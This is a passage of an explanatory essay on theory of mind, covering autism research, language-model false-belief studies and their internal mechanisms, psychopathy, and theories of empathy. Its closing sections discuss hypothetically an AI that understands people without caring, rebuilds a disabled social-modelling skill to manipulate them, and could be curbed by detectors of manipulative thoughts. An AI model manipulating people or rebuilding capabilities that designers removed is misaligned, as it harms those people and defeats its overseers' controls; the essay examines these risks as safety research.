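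Their conclusion depends on the subtraction. Before it, scores on the false-belief stories correlated with IQ at 0.70, almost as strongly as scores on the mechanical stories, at 0.74. The subtraction removes whatever reasoning the three kinds of story share, but on Byrnes's view people use this shared reasoning to understand both machines and minds. The study therefore can't show that understanding false beliefs is independent of intelligence. The strong correlations don't prove Byrnes right either, because the children ranged from intellectually disabled to well above average, and such a wide range makes almost any link with IQ look stronger.

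Both sides can explain a moderate link with intelligence. In Leslie's model, the theory-of-mind mechanism supplies the candidate beliefs, but a more general process has to select one. On the general view, intelligence is only part of what a person needs, just as a very clever person can be a poor mechanic if they have spent little time with engines. This could also explain why autistic children did worse on the Sally and Anne task than children with Down syndrome who had lower IQs, if the autistic children had paid less attention to people or learned less from them.

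### When misunderstanding runs both ways

These studies use non-autistic social behaviour as the standard and test how closely autistic people can match it. In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that this describes only half of the problem, because non-autistic people also fail to understand autistic people. He called this mutual failure the "double empathy problem".

Rosanna Edey and others tested part of this idea in 2016. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to act out interactions, such as mocking, by moving two triangles. Non-autistic viewers were better at recognising the interaction when a non-autistic person had made the animation. The adolescents in the 2018 study of compensation also watched triangles, so some of their low scores might reflect a mismatch with whoever designed the animations rather than a general weakness in understanding minds.

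Catherine Crompton and others studied whether people communicate better with people like themselves. In an experiment published in 2020, the first person in a chain of eight heard a story and retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on. Chains of autistic people preserved the story about as well as chains of non-autistic people, but chains that alternated between the two lost more details. However, the experiment had only nine chains. In their larger version with 311 people, published in 2025, mixed chains did as well as the others.

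The larger study weakens the claim that mixed groups share information less well. Both studies still count against the idea that autistic people are generally poor at communicating, since chains of autistic people did well in both. But passing on a story is different from working out what another person believes, so neither study tests Milton's claim about mutual understanding very directly.

If people do understand those like themselves more easily, simulation theory can explain this simply, because a person's own mind is a better model of a similar mind than of a different one. A general learner could show the same pattern if it had more experience of similar people. That would explain why non-autistic people misread autistic people, whom they may seldom meet. It explains less well why autistic people misread non-autistic people, because autistic people usually grow up among non-autistic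 people and should have learned to predict them best.

Many participants in the 2019 study said that they understood atypical minds better than neurotypical ones, which favours simulation. But nobody tested how accurately they understood either group. One woman said that conversation usually went very well with autistic people, and with non-autistic people who were comfortable without much eye contact or small talk. These conversations may have been easier because she no longer had to spend effort on pretending, even if she didn't predict these people any better.

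## How language models predict what people think and do

Even when autistic people reason deliberately about others, inborn mechanisms may still contribute to their answers. Language models are a cleaner test of what general learning can achieve, because developers train them to predict the next word in vast amounts of text and design no part of them for thinking about minds. The same components handle recipes, tax law and the story of Sally and Anne. A model that works out where Sally will look must therefore have learned to do so by a method that applies to any subject.

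The text that language models learn from is full of people explaining what others think and want, so a model may inherit a theory of mind that humans worked out instead of discovering one for itself. Its success can show that general learning is enough to pick up the idea of belief from human talk, but not how humans came to have the idea, or whether a learner could get it by watching people in silence. Adult homesigners in Nicaragua seem to have found it hard to learn the idea that way.

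In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network, without using language, to predict what simple computer-controlled agents would do next as they moved around small grids of coloured objects. The agents preferred different objects, and some could see only the squares near them. From a few rounds of a new agent's behaviour, the network could predict which object the agent would head for. In a test modelled on the Sally and Anne task, objects sometimes changed places out of an agent's sight. The network correctly predicted that the agent would still tend to go to the old location.

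This network learned from behaviour alone to predict what agents would do when their information was outdated, although nobody had told it that agents can be wrong. But the agents it observed were far simpler than people. Its designers had also given it one part for summarising an agent's lasting character and another for the agent's current state of mind, which supplied some of the structure that a general learner would have to find. A language model's designers don't build in this structure, but its training text contains a great deal of information about minds.

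### From answering questions to playing games

Researchers began by giving language models the tests that psychologists give children. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 75% of Michal Kosinski's false-belief tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. James Strachan and others found that it matched adults on false-belief tasks and understood irony better than they did. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that the tests Strachan's team used were probably in GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 might have memorized the answers. Kosinski avoided this problem by using newly written stories.

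Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to a story could make GPT-3.5, an earlier model, answer wrongly. In the original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered as if the person falsely believed it held chocolate. It might have learned the story without learning the reasoning. But Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that language models avoid many of their mistakes on Ullman's stories when the story spells out what follows from a detail, such as that people can see through a transparent bag. In those cases the models had missed what the detail implied rather than a fact about beliefs.

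Recent tests measure whether models can act on what they know about someone's beliefs. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) had 28 models play a text game in teams of two. The model reads about people who enter and leave a room and move objects between containers. It then learns which player must name the contents of one container. A right answer earns a point, but telling a teammate the answer loses half a point. The model should therefore tell a teammate who has a false belief, but not one who is already right.

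Models older than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, did no better than chance when they had to act without writing out their reasoning first. The newest models matched the human players at judging what others knew. When they could reason in writing, the best models were almost perfect. The study had only ten human players, recruited through online groups about AI safety, so the comparison with people is rough.

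Ackerman then examined some of the more successful models more closely, still without letting them reason in writing. The table shows their average scores when they had to act, when they only had to answer a question about who knew or believed what, and when they had to act but received a list of what each player knew and believed. Guessing between the two plausible actions would give 50%.

| What the model has to judge | Acting | Answering a question | Acting with a list |
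|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a teammate knows the answer | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| Whether a teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 100% | 97% |
| Whether the model itself knows the answer | 53% | 62% | 92% |

These models could nearly always say what a teammate with a false belief thought was in the container, but often acted as if they didn't know. Most of their errors came from telling people things they already knew. The list brought their scores close to 100%, so they understood the rules and could choose the right action once they had the relevant facts.

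The last row is hard to explain if language models predict others by mental simulation. A system that used its own mind to model others should find its own knowledge easiest to judge, but these models were worst at recognising that something might have changed while they were "outside" the room. Children also seem to understand their own ignorance late, after the age of five.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the best choice depends on what each player knows about the other. Two copies of a model each play someone with a profession, and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker, the other is a sailor, and the words are "bread", "anchor", "salt" and "time". If both know who the other is, they should choose "salt", which is related to both jobs. If only the baker knows, the baker should choose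 "anchor", the sailor's natural choice. The sailor knows that the baker knows, and should choose "anchor" too. If neither knows the other's job, the best choice is "time", a common word unrelated to either job.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right almost every time in the first two situations. In the third, it struggled unless instructed to think about what the other player knew. Most of the 13 other models, nearly all of them small or medium-sized, did poorly whenever one player lacked information. They often treated what they knew as known to both players, an error that resembles the curse of knowledge in people.

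Competitive games show a similar gap between stronger and weaker models. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 251 people in two games against computer opponents. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In the other, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponents differed in how far they reasoned about the player's expectations. People did slightly worse against more sophisticated opponents, while GPT-5 did better and outscored people against opponents at every level. DeepSeek's model did worse than people overall. These opponents followed fixed programs, which may be easier for a computer to work out than a human rival.

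### How much of the difficulty concerns minds

A model can fail a test about beliefs because it loses track of who moved what. To see how often this happens, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, had the older model GPT-4o translate stories into lists of events. An ordinary program then kept a record of where everything was and what each character had seen or heard. With this record, GPT-4o's score rose from 61% to 88% on one test, where people scored 83%, and from 42% to 89% on another, where people scored 94%.

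Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mostly measure how well a model follows events. But their program also recorded what each character had seen, which is a large part of working out what the character believes, so the program did some of the theory-of-mind reasoning for the model. They inspected 40 of the remaining mistakes and attributed 27 to reasoning about beliefs and other possibilities, and the rest to errors in the record.

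Models can also get the right answer for a poor reason. Trott and colleagues had found that the word "thinks" makes language models more likely to choose an object's old location. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on the same stories and found that this tendency helps when a character is mistaken but hurts when the character is right. One of the models was OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so they could check that the stories were not in it. When a question used "thinks", the version with 32 billion parameters answered 98% of false-belief questions correctly but only 35% of true-belief questions. When the question described an action instead, such as going to get the book, it scored 83% and 75% respectively.

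Children who have just begun to pass false-belief tasks make a similar mistake about people who know the truth. Children and language models may both have learned that people seldom talk about a belief that is plainly right, which misleads them in a test that mixes true-belief and false-belief stories.

Language models learn to pass false-belief tasks late in training. OLMo 2 did so long after it had mastered grammar. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed OLMo 2 and another family of models through training, and found that only those with enough parameters and training text did better than chance. The models were also more likely to attribute a false belief after the word "thinks", even when the character's belief was true.

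### Predicting the choices of real people

A model that predicts real people has to allow for their habits and mistakes, whereas the right answer in a false-belief story follows from what the character knows. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and others trained a language model called Centaur to predict human behaviour. They started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own models did. It also predicted choices well when an experiment had a different cover story from the one in its training data.

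Critics accepted that Centaur predicts well but doubted that it works like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and others found that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with misleading ones. Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given under the original instructions, so it can't have relied only on understanding the task.

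Centaur may predict choices accurately partly because its input includes the participant's earlier choices. Someone who has chosen the left-hand option eight times in a row will probably choose it again, whatever the task is about. A model can make many accurate predictions from such patterns without inferring what the person believes or wants. So although Centaur is strong evidence that general learning can predict behaviour, it provides only weak evidence about theory of mind.

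### Swapping signals between stories

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it gets its answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion parameters. They studied its attention heads, small components that move information between positions in the text. The model has 1,920 of them, arranged in 48 layers that run in sequence.

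They took the output of a single head while the model read one story and put it into the model while it read another. In the first story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. The owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane without her knowing, so she would look for it on Elm Avenue. In the second story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches the owner move it to Elm Avenue. She would again look for it on Elm Avenue, but this time her belief is correct.

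Suppose a head signals that a belief is out of date. If the researchers put its output from the first story into the second, the model should treat Alice's belief as out of date there too and lean towards Juniper Lane, where the truck was at the start. Juniper Lane is not the right answer to either story, so a head that only carried over the first story's answer could not produce this effect.

Before a language model chooses a word, it gives every possible word a score. Sahin and colleagues used these scores to measure the effect of each head:

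effect = (score of Juniper Lane − score of Elm Avenue) after the swap − the same difference before the swap

If Juniper Lane scored 4 and Elm Avenue 10 before the swap, and they scored 7 and 9 after it, the difference would have gone from −6 to −2, so the head's effect would be 4.

Sahin and colleagues used a different pair of stories to look for heads that carry the answer. Alice misses the move in both stories, but the two streets are swapped, so only the answer changes. Mostly different heads had large effects this time. The heads that signalled an outdated belief were concentrated in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer in layers 36 to 46. When a pair of stories differed in both respects, the sum of each head's two separate effects predicted its combined effect with a correlation of 0.98. The model seems to first determine whether the belief is out of date, then retrieve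 the old or new location accordingly. Sahin and colleagues found a similar division in a second model, Gemma-2-27B.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

The same method can show whether the first set of heads is specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues wrote matching stories in which a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves. They also wrote short Python programs, which involve nobody who sees, believes or wants anything. Each program makes a list and then either copies it or gives it a second name. If the program later changes the list, the copy is out of date, but the second name still refers to the current version.

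Largely the same heads signalled the difference for beliefs, photographs and lists in a computer program. Across all the heads in Qwen, their effects correlated at 0.87 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. By this measure, beliefs had at least as much in common with code as with photographs.

A correlation shows that the same heads are active, but those heads might be sending different signals. To test this, Sahin and colleagues chose 22 heads that signal outdated beliefs and measured, for each kind of question, how the heads' output differs between outdated and up-to-date cases. They then added this difference to the heads' output while the model answered another kind of question. The table shows how far each signal shifted the model's answers towards the alternative, compared with the signal from questions of the same kind.

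| Questions the model was answering | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal taken from photographs changed what the model said about Alice's belief slightly more than a signal taken from beliefs did. Subtracting the signal had the opposite effect. The signals had almost no effect when shuffled among the heads, so the changes weren't just caused by disturbing the model. But the lower rows show that the transfer is incomplete, and each kind of question probably also involves something specific to it.

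Sahin and colleagues also traced how the signal reaches the answer. Stories about false and true beliefs produce different patterns in the model's internal state. The researchers added the difference between these patterns to the model's state as it processed a true-belief story, just before the attention heads that retrieve the answer. Those heads then shifted attention from the current location towards the old one.

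Qwen, which learned by a general method, uses the same attention heads to reason about a mistaken person and an outdated list. This fits Byrnes's view that one general toolkit is enough for reasoning about both beliefs and engines. The result shows that ordinary training can find such a solution, but not that human brains use it. In people, by contrast, the right temporoparietal junction responds differently to beliefs and photographs.

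Perner and colleagues' objection to the photograph task also applies here, because an old photograph or a copied list is out of date but not false. The shared heads may only mark something as an old version. That is enough to predict where Alice will go, but it is not the same as understanding that she is wrong. A story about a false signpost would help distinguish these possibilities.

Sahin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied two mid-sized models and used only three basic stories, each with two possible answers. They didn't test desires, lies, or beliefs about other people's beliefs. The models could be following an abstract template for stories of this type, and other parts of the models might still deal only with beliefs. It is also unclear whether the same heads matter in more complicated stories. In 2025, Melanie Sclar and others used a program to search for especially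 difficult stories, and GPT-4o answered only 9% of them correctly.

### Keeping track of who believes what

If a story has several characters, a model also has to track which belief belongs to whom. Prakash and colleagues described in 2025 how language models do this through a process they call a lookback. The model attaches the same label to a piece of information and to the later place in the text where that information will be used. Attention heads then match the two labels and retrieve the information. A further signal, which depends on whether one character can see what another does, controls whether the model updates the first character's beliefs to include the change.

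Sahin and colleagues suggest that their results describe another part of this process. The heads they found would determine whether the model fetches the old or the current version, and the lookback would find that version in the text. A lookback could just as well track which drink is in which glass, so this part needn't be specific to minds either.

Other researchers have trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read information from a model's internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Zhu and colleagues applied probes to the activity of attention heads in two models with about seven billion parameters each. The probes could separately detect what a character believed and what was really the case. The models therefore kept the character's view apart from the reader's, as a child must do with Sally.

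There is also evidence that language models use some of the same units for theory of mind and for understanding non-literal language, such as jokes and hints. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 models and found that those that did better on theory-of-mind tasks also tended to understand non-literal language better, with a correlation of 0.68. In 20 of the models, they then looked for units that distinguished stories requiring theory of mind from similar stories that didn't, and switched off these units, which made up at most 1% of each model. Scores on both types of task fell more than when they switched off the same number of units that didn't make this distinction.

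One way Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the units was to compare stories about beliefs and desires with control stories that included outdated photographs. These units were among those with the clearest effects. This result may be compatible with the finding that the same heads handle beliefs and photographs, because a model may contain both shared and more selective parts. One team searched for what beliefs and photographs have in common, while the other searched for what sets them apart. Switching off the selective units also made the models worse at entity tracking, the ability to keep track of what is where as a situation changes, so even units chosen because they responded differently to beliefs seem to have a more general role. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", and the results varied with the stories they used to choose the units.

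### When predictions and explanations don't match

A theory of mind should make it possible to predict actions from beliefs and desires, and to infer beliefs and desires from actions, whatever the subject. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could do this.

In Muchovej and colleagues' first task, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he may dislike one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. The sensible prediction is the box, unless Jason believes it contains only the fruit he dislikes. The researchers tried all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. They compared GPT-4o's answers with a set of rules that imitate human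 judgment by weighing beliefs, desires and effort, and with simpler rules that left out one or more of these. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with the full set. The box was the right answer in 85% of cases, but GPT-4o did better than a rule that always chose it.

The second task had the same logical structure. Jason is at a film festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. GPT-4o's answers again matched the full set of rules best, but less closely than in the first task. Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether its answers about fruit matched those to the corresponding questions about films.

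| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| What Jason will do | 0.48 |
| What Jason believes | 0.78 |
| What Jason wants | 0.18 |
| What Jason believes and wants, together | 0.39 |

GPT-4o's answers were also inconsistent within a single task. Muchovej and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to its predictions of Jason's actions to work out what it should infer from seeing him act, but its actual inferences were different. It also often failed a more lenient test, which accepted any explanation that would lead GPT-4o itself to predict the action it was explaining. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o handles social tasks without a single model of how mental states cause behaviour.

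The two tasks may be less alike than their logic suggests. Walking 50 steps for a piece of fruit takes little effort, but 85 minutes is a long wait for a film, and Jason might reasonably settle for a romance. This could explain part of the mismatch in predictions, but probably not why the inferences about desire had so little in common.

The result is also specific to one model. In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May of that year. They didn't let it reason in writing, and took its answers from the probabilities it gave to the first words of a reply. They expected other models to do no better. In Ackerman's game, however, models from before GPT-5 failed when they had to act immediately, while some later ones succeeded. This is a reason not to assume that current models would give the same result as GPT-4o, although the game didn't check whether a model's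 predictions fit its explanations.

### Whether inconsistency rules out a model of minds

People's reasoning about minds is inconsistent too. In the story of the two-coloured robot, most adults named one box while looking at the other, and preschoolers who took many false-belief tasks all got some right and some wrong. On one of the tests Yi and colleagues used, people score noticeably lower when a conversation counts only if every answer about it is correct. People have a theory of mind despite these inconsistencies, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove that a reasoner lacks one.

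The degree of inconsistency matters, but Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules that imitate people, not with people doing the same tasks. They expected a system with a real theory of mind to score close to the maximum. But explaining an action is often harder than predicting one, just as many mechanics who know what a bad fuel pump does will still misdiagnose one. We should therefore expect some mismatch between explanations and predictions even from someone with a good model of other minds.

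A system may also have the right information and fail to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. In the test stories, a character lacks an important fact. For example, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps without knowing that they have gone mouldy. The model was right 99.4% of the time about what the character knew, but only 28.9% of the time about what the character would do. Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time. The model usually predicted what someone who knew the facts would do, as a three-year-old does when saying that Sally will look in the box.

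When the researchers reminded the model of the character's state of mind, it predicted the action correctly 63.2% of the time. Much of its original failure therefore came from not using what it could already state. But more than a third of its answers were still wrong, so this wasn't the only problem. Saxena and colleagues note that the improvement doesn't prove the model had all the knowledge it needed, since the reminder may have supplied some of it.

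GPT-4o's inconsistency is stronger evidence that it lacks a general model of minds than that it has no model of minds at all. It might have had separate, narrower models for walking to a basket and for waiting for a film. Adults would probably connect the two easily, because both depend on whether Jason will go to some trouble to get what he likes. If people were far more consistent than GPT-4o on the same questions, this would support Muchovej and colleagues' conclusion about GPT-4o.

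GPT-4o was most consistent about beliefs and least consistent about desires. It may handle beliefs with a general mechanism for outdated information, like the one in Qwen, which would work equally well for fruit and films but wouldn't help it work out what Jason wants. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o has this mechanism, but the possibility is a reason to test beliefs and desires separately, since a model that reliably tracks what people believe may still be poor at working out what they want.

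## Understanding people without caring about them

Language models learn to predict people without any part designed for social life. If general learning is enough for this, an AI system could understand people well without the inborn social drives that make most humans care about one another. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion when he argued that an AI could model a person directly, without using its own mind as the model. This is only a possibility. Such a system might still be harmless, and its designers might find another way to make it care.

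### Prediction, shared feeling and concern

Suppose a friend watches Sally walk towards the basket that no longer holds her chocolate. The friend predicts that Sally will look inside and be disappointed. The friend may also feel disappointed too, which is shared feeling. She may want to spare Sally the disappointment, which is concern, and so tell her about the box. People use the word "empathy" for the prediction, the shared feeling and the concern.

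Predicting people, sharing their feelings and caring about them can each occur without the others. A swindler has to predict people but doesn't need to share their feelings. Someone who finds other people's distress unbearable may share it and leave the room instead of helping. A surgeon may care a great deal about a patient's pain without feeling any. Working out what somebody feels counts as prediction rather than sharing, because a person can correctly judge that Sally is sad and feel nothing.

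### Evidence from psychopathy

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness. If humans can predict other people without caring about them, people with these traits should show it. Clinicians usually assess the traits with a 20-item checklist scored out of 40, and many treat 30 as the threshold for psychopathy. Researchers also use questionnaires to study these traits in ordinary people, who have them to different degrees.

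Patricia Lockwood and others tested 110 adults for *Dissecting empathy* (2013). According to *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, people with more psychopathic traits shared others' feelings less but were no worse at working out what others thought. People with more autistic traits showed the opposite pattern.

Boys with psychopathic tendencies also do well on standard tests. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, all of these boys scored the maximum of 14 on tasks about what people think, including what one person thinks about another's thoughts. Comparison boys averaged 13.9 and autistic boys 13.2. But the tasks were too easy to reveal a small weakness. On a harder test with animated shapes, the boys with psychopathic tendencies averaged 12.3 and the comparison boys 13.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

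A larger body of evidence does show a small weakness. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies of 7,463 people and found a correlation of −0.126 between psychopathic traits and theory-of-mind scores. If both follow a bell curve, about 46% of people with above-average psychopathic traits would have above-average theory of mind, compared with 54% of everyone else. The correlation was much the same for understanding thoughts as for understanding feelings. Song and colleagues conclude that poor theory of mind is not a core part of psychopathy. They also doubt that psychopathic people are unusually skilled at reading minds, and suggest that some of their flattery and deception may be rather shallow.

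Gillespie and Abu-Akel, in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025), asked 92 adults questions about a film of four friends at dinner. Those who described themselves as more callous made fewer mistakes about what the characters were thinking, partly because they read less into the characters' behaviour. Most of the participants were young women, and their average scores for psychopathic traits were higher than in most community samples, so the result needs repeating.

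Psychopathic people may differ more in how often they think about other minds than in how well they can do it. *Thinking about Others' Minds* cites a 2018 study by Drayton and others, who tested prisoners on what another person could see. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores could take the other person's perspective when the task required it. When it didn't, the other person's view interfered less with their own judgments than it did for other prisoners. Prisoners who showed less interference also tended to have more assault charges.

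Drayton's team took this to mean that psychopathic people don't automatically consider other perspectives, which would let them ignore a victim's point of view until it became useful. But Conway and colleagues had found no sign that such interference depends on what a figure can see, and an arrow can produce it too. So the prisoners may have differed in how strongly a figure directs their attention.

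### How much psychopathic people feel

Psychopathy is an example of prediction without concern only if psychopathic people also lack concern, and the evidence that they do is less secure than their reputation suggests. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored at least 30 on the checklist. Imagining another person's pain usually evokes empathy and concern, but Decety and colleagues concluded from the men's brain activity that it did not in those with high scores.

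Other scans suggest that psychopathic people can correctly identify what someone feels while reacting to it less. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a study of adolescents with conduct problems and callous traits. They judged the feelings of cartoon characters as well as other adolescents did, but their amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded more weakly. The researchers measured this response over each whole trial, so the weaker response could reflect the adolescents' first reaction to the cartoon rather than how they worked out the answer.

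A review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and others challenges the idea that psychopathic people lack empathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises the review, which covers 66 studies of 5,711 people assessed with the checklist. Of the 1,672 results, 89% were not statistically significant. Small studies often miss real effects, but if that were the main reason for the non-significant results, studies with more statistical power should have found effects more often. They found them less often, in about 11% of their results compared with 19% in the weaker studies.

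Many of the tests in the review asked people to describe their own empathy or to name emotions in faces. Neither measures whether someone will act to spare another person pain. The review therefore weakens the claim that psychopathic people can't share feelings, but it provides less evidence about how much they care.

Psychopathy is good evidence that an adult can understand people reasonably well and still exploit them. It can't show that this understanding would develop without any social drives, because psychopathic people grow up with human brains and may still have weaker versions of the usual drives.

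### How inborn drives could find the concept of a person

If understanding people doesn't produce concern for them, something else must, and Byrnes offers an explanation in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the cortex, and a steering system, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning system starts with no knowledge and builds a model of the world, including people. The steering system is inborn and makes some things rewarding and others unpleasant.

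The steering system can't read the learned model, which Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. Suppose Rita makes a remark implying that she thinks her colleague is stupid. The colleague's understanding of this is a pattern of activity among neurons that had no fixed meaning at birth. Evolution could not have wired that pattern to hurt feelings, because neurons come to represent Rita or her remark only through learning.

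His solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* works roughly like this:

1. Inborn detectors in the brainstem respond to simple signs of another human, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that means "I am thinking of a person".
2. The brain learns which thoughts usually accompany this signal. Later, the mere thought of an absent friend can switch it on, just as hearing about a spider can make someone jittery before they see it.
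3. The brain also learns, from its owner's experience, which thoughts accompany feelings such as stress or pleasure.
4. When the person signal comes on, it briefly turns attention away from the owner's own body. If a woman called Zoe looks stressed, the thought of stress now concerns Zoe, but it still sends the steering system the signal it learned to send for the owner's stress.
5. The steering system receives both signals together and can treat the stress as someone else's.

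Byrnes calls the result a "transient empathetic simulation". It is involuntary, lasts a fraction of a second, and applies only to feelings. The steering system could not use the information that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, because it contains no concept of a saxophone.

The echo is not yet concern. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes points out that envy and schadenfreude also depend on noticing what another person feels. He therefore proposes a further circuit, which works approximately like this:

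own reward = friendliness × importance × how pleased the other person seems

Suppose friendliness is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and someone seems displeased at a level of −2. If that person is a friendly neighbour with importance 1, the observer's reward is −2, which feels bad and gives the observer a reason to help. For a friendly boss with importance 3, the reward is −6. For an enemy with importance 1, the reward is +2, and the observer enjoys the displeasure.

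Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds most strongly during eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about the observer. The observer therefore learns to seek situations in which other people feel pleased while thinking about them.

Byrnes is very confident about the division into two systems, the inborn detectors and the learned predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the shift of attention and the echo, which are newer ideas. He describes the specific social drives, including the circuit for compassion and spite, as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where in the brain the person signal is. To find it, he suggests locating an inborn face detector and then testing the cells it connects to, one group at a time.

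He thinks the wish to be liked is inborn partly because it varies so much between people and seems almost absent in some psychopaths. This is weak evidence, since learned habits vary too. But if the account is broadly right, an AI with only the learning system could know exactly how stressed Zoe was and would have no internal reaction to it.

### Leaving people out of the model

One response would be to build an AI that can't understand people well enough to manipulate them. Engineers might put the ability to understand people in a separate part of the system, then switch that part off or make it give wrong answers.

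Byrnes argues that this would fail. A very capable AI would also need a general ability to learn new skills, such as repairing a device that nobody has invented yet. If its goal were to earn money, manipulating people would often help, so it would have a reason to use its general ability to rebuild the missing skill from scratch. Byrnes compares this to autistic people who learn to model others without relying on the usual social instincts, though he acknowledges that this view of autism is controversial.

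The argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning and meets people regularly. A system that stopped learning after training could not rebuild a skill it had lost. Compensation in humans also suggests that a rebuilt skill may be slower and less reliable than the original, at least for a while. Switching off a part could therefore help for a while, but relying on this for long would be risky.

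*Thoughts on Human Models* discusses the more drastic proposal of withholding data about humans. An AI that had never encountered any such data would not know that there was anyone to manipulate. This avoids Byrnes's objection, because even a very good general learner needs data to learn from.

It is difficult to keep information about people out of the training data, because code contains comments and variable names that people wrote for each other, and a mathematics problem reveals something about whoever set it. Qwen also used largely the same attention heads for outdated beliefs and outdated lists in computer programs. A model trained only on code might therefore develop much of the mechanism for tracking false beliefs before it learned that anyone had beliefs.

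Even if the data contained no trace of people, Byrnes doubts that the resulting AI would be useful enough to justify the effort. It might design a computer chip, but it couldn't advise a patient or judge whether a plan would hurt someone. It would also have no evidence about what people want, so it wouldn't care about them or be able to manipulate them.

Byrnes prefers to work on motivation. Engineers could train a detector to recognise when an AI is thinking about manipulating someone, and make such thoughts unpleasant so that the AI turns to something else. He thinks a detector that mostly works is feasible, but one that always works may be impossible.

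### Whether caring could spread from self to others

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disagrees that concern needs special inborn machinery. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, he accepts that any powerful enough learner will come to model other minds, and that this alone involves no empathy. But he argues that empathy tends to appear when a system also has to learn what is rewarding.

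No animal can experience every possible situation, so its brain has to estimate how rewarding a new one would be from its similarity to earlier ones. Eating chocolate and watching Sally eat chocolate have a lot in common, and a brain that represents them in similar ways may predict some reward for both. Representing oneself and others completely separately would mean learning every concept twice, which would take about twice as much storage and data.

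Byrnes replied in the comments under the essay that each time the brain predicts a reward from Sally's chocolate, no chocolate arrives. The brain should treat this as an error and correct its prediction, until it predicts a reward only for its owner's chocolate.

A small model shows both effects. Suppose it predicts reward by adding two weights. The first applies whenever anyone eats chocolate, and the second only when the model's owner does. Eating chocolate gives the owner a reward of 10, and watching Sally eat it gives 0. Both weights start at 0, and after each error the model adjusts every weight it used by the same amount.

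| Experience so far | Weight for anybody eating | Extra weight for the owner eating | Prediction for the owner | Prediction for Sally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the owner eating | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Many cases of both | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The middle row is Millidge's argument and the last row is Byrnes's reply. Since adults still have empathy, Byrnes concludes that something must protect it from correction. He suspects that when the brain detects that a feeling belongs to someone else, it doesn't send the error signal.

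Millidge answered that people often do lose empathy with experience, for example when they see a lot of suffering. Where empathy persists, he thinks the brain may use the initial empathy for other purposes, such as sharing a friend's happiness or enjoying a rival's failure. This is close to Byrnes's account, although Byrnes immediately asked how the brain would tell a friend from a rival.

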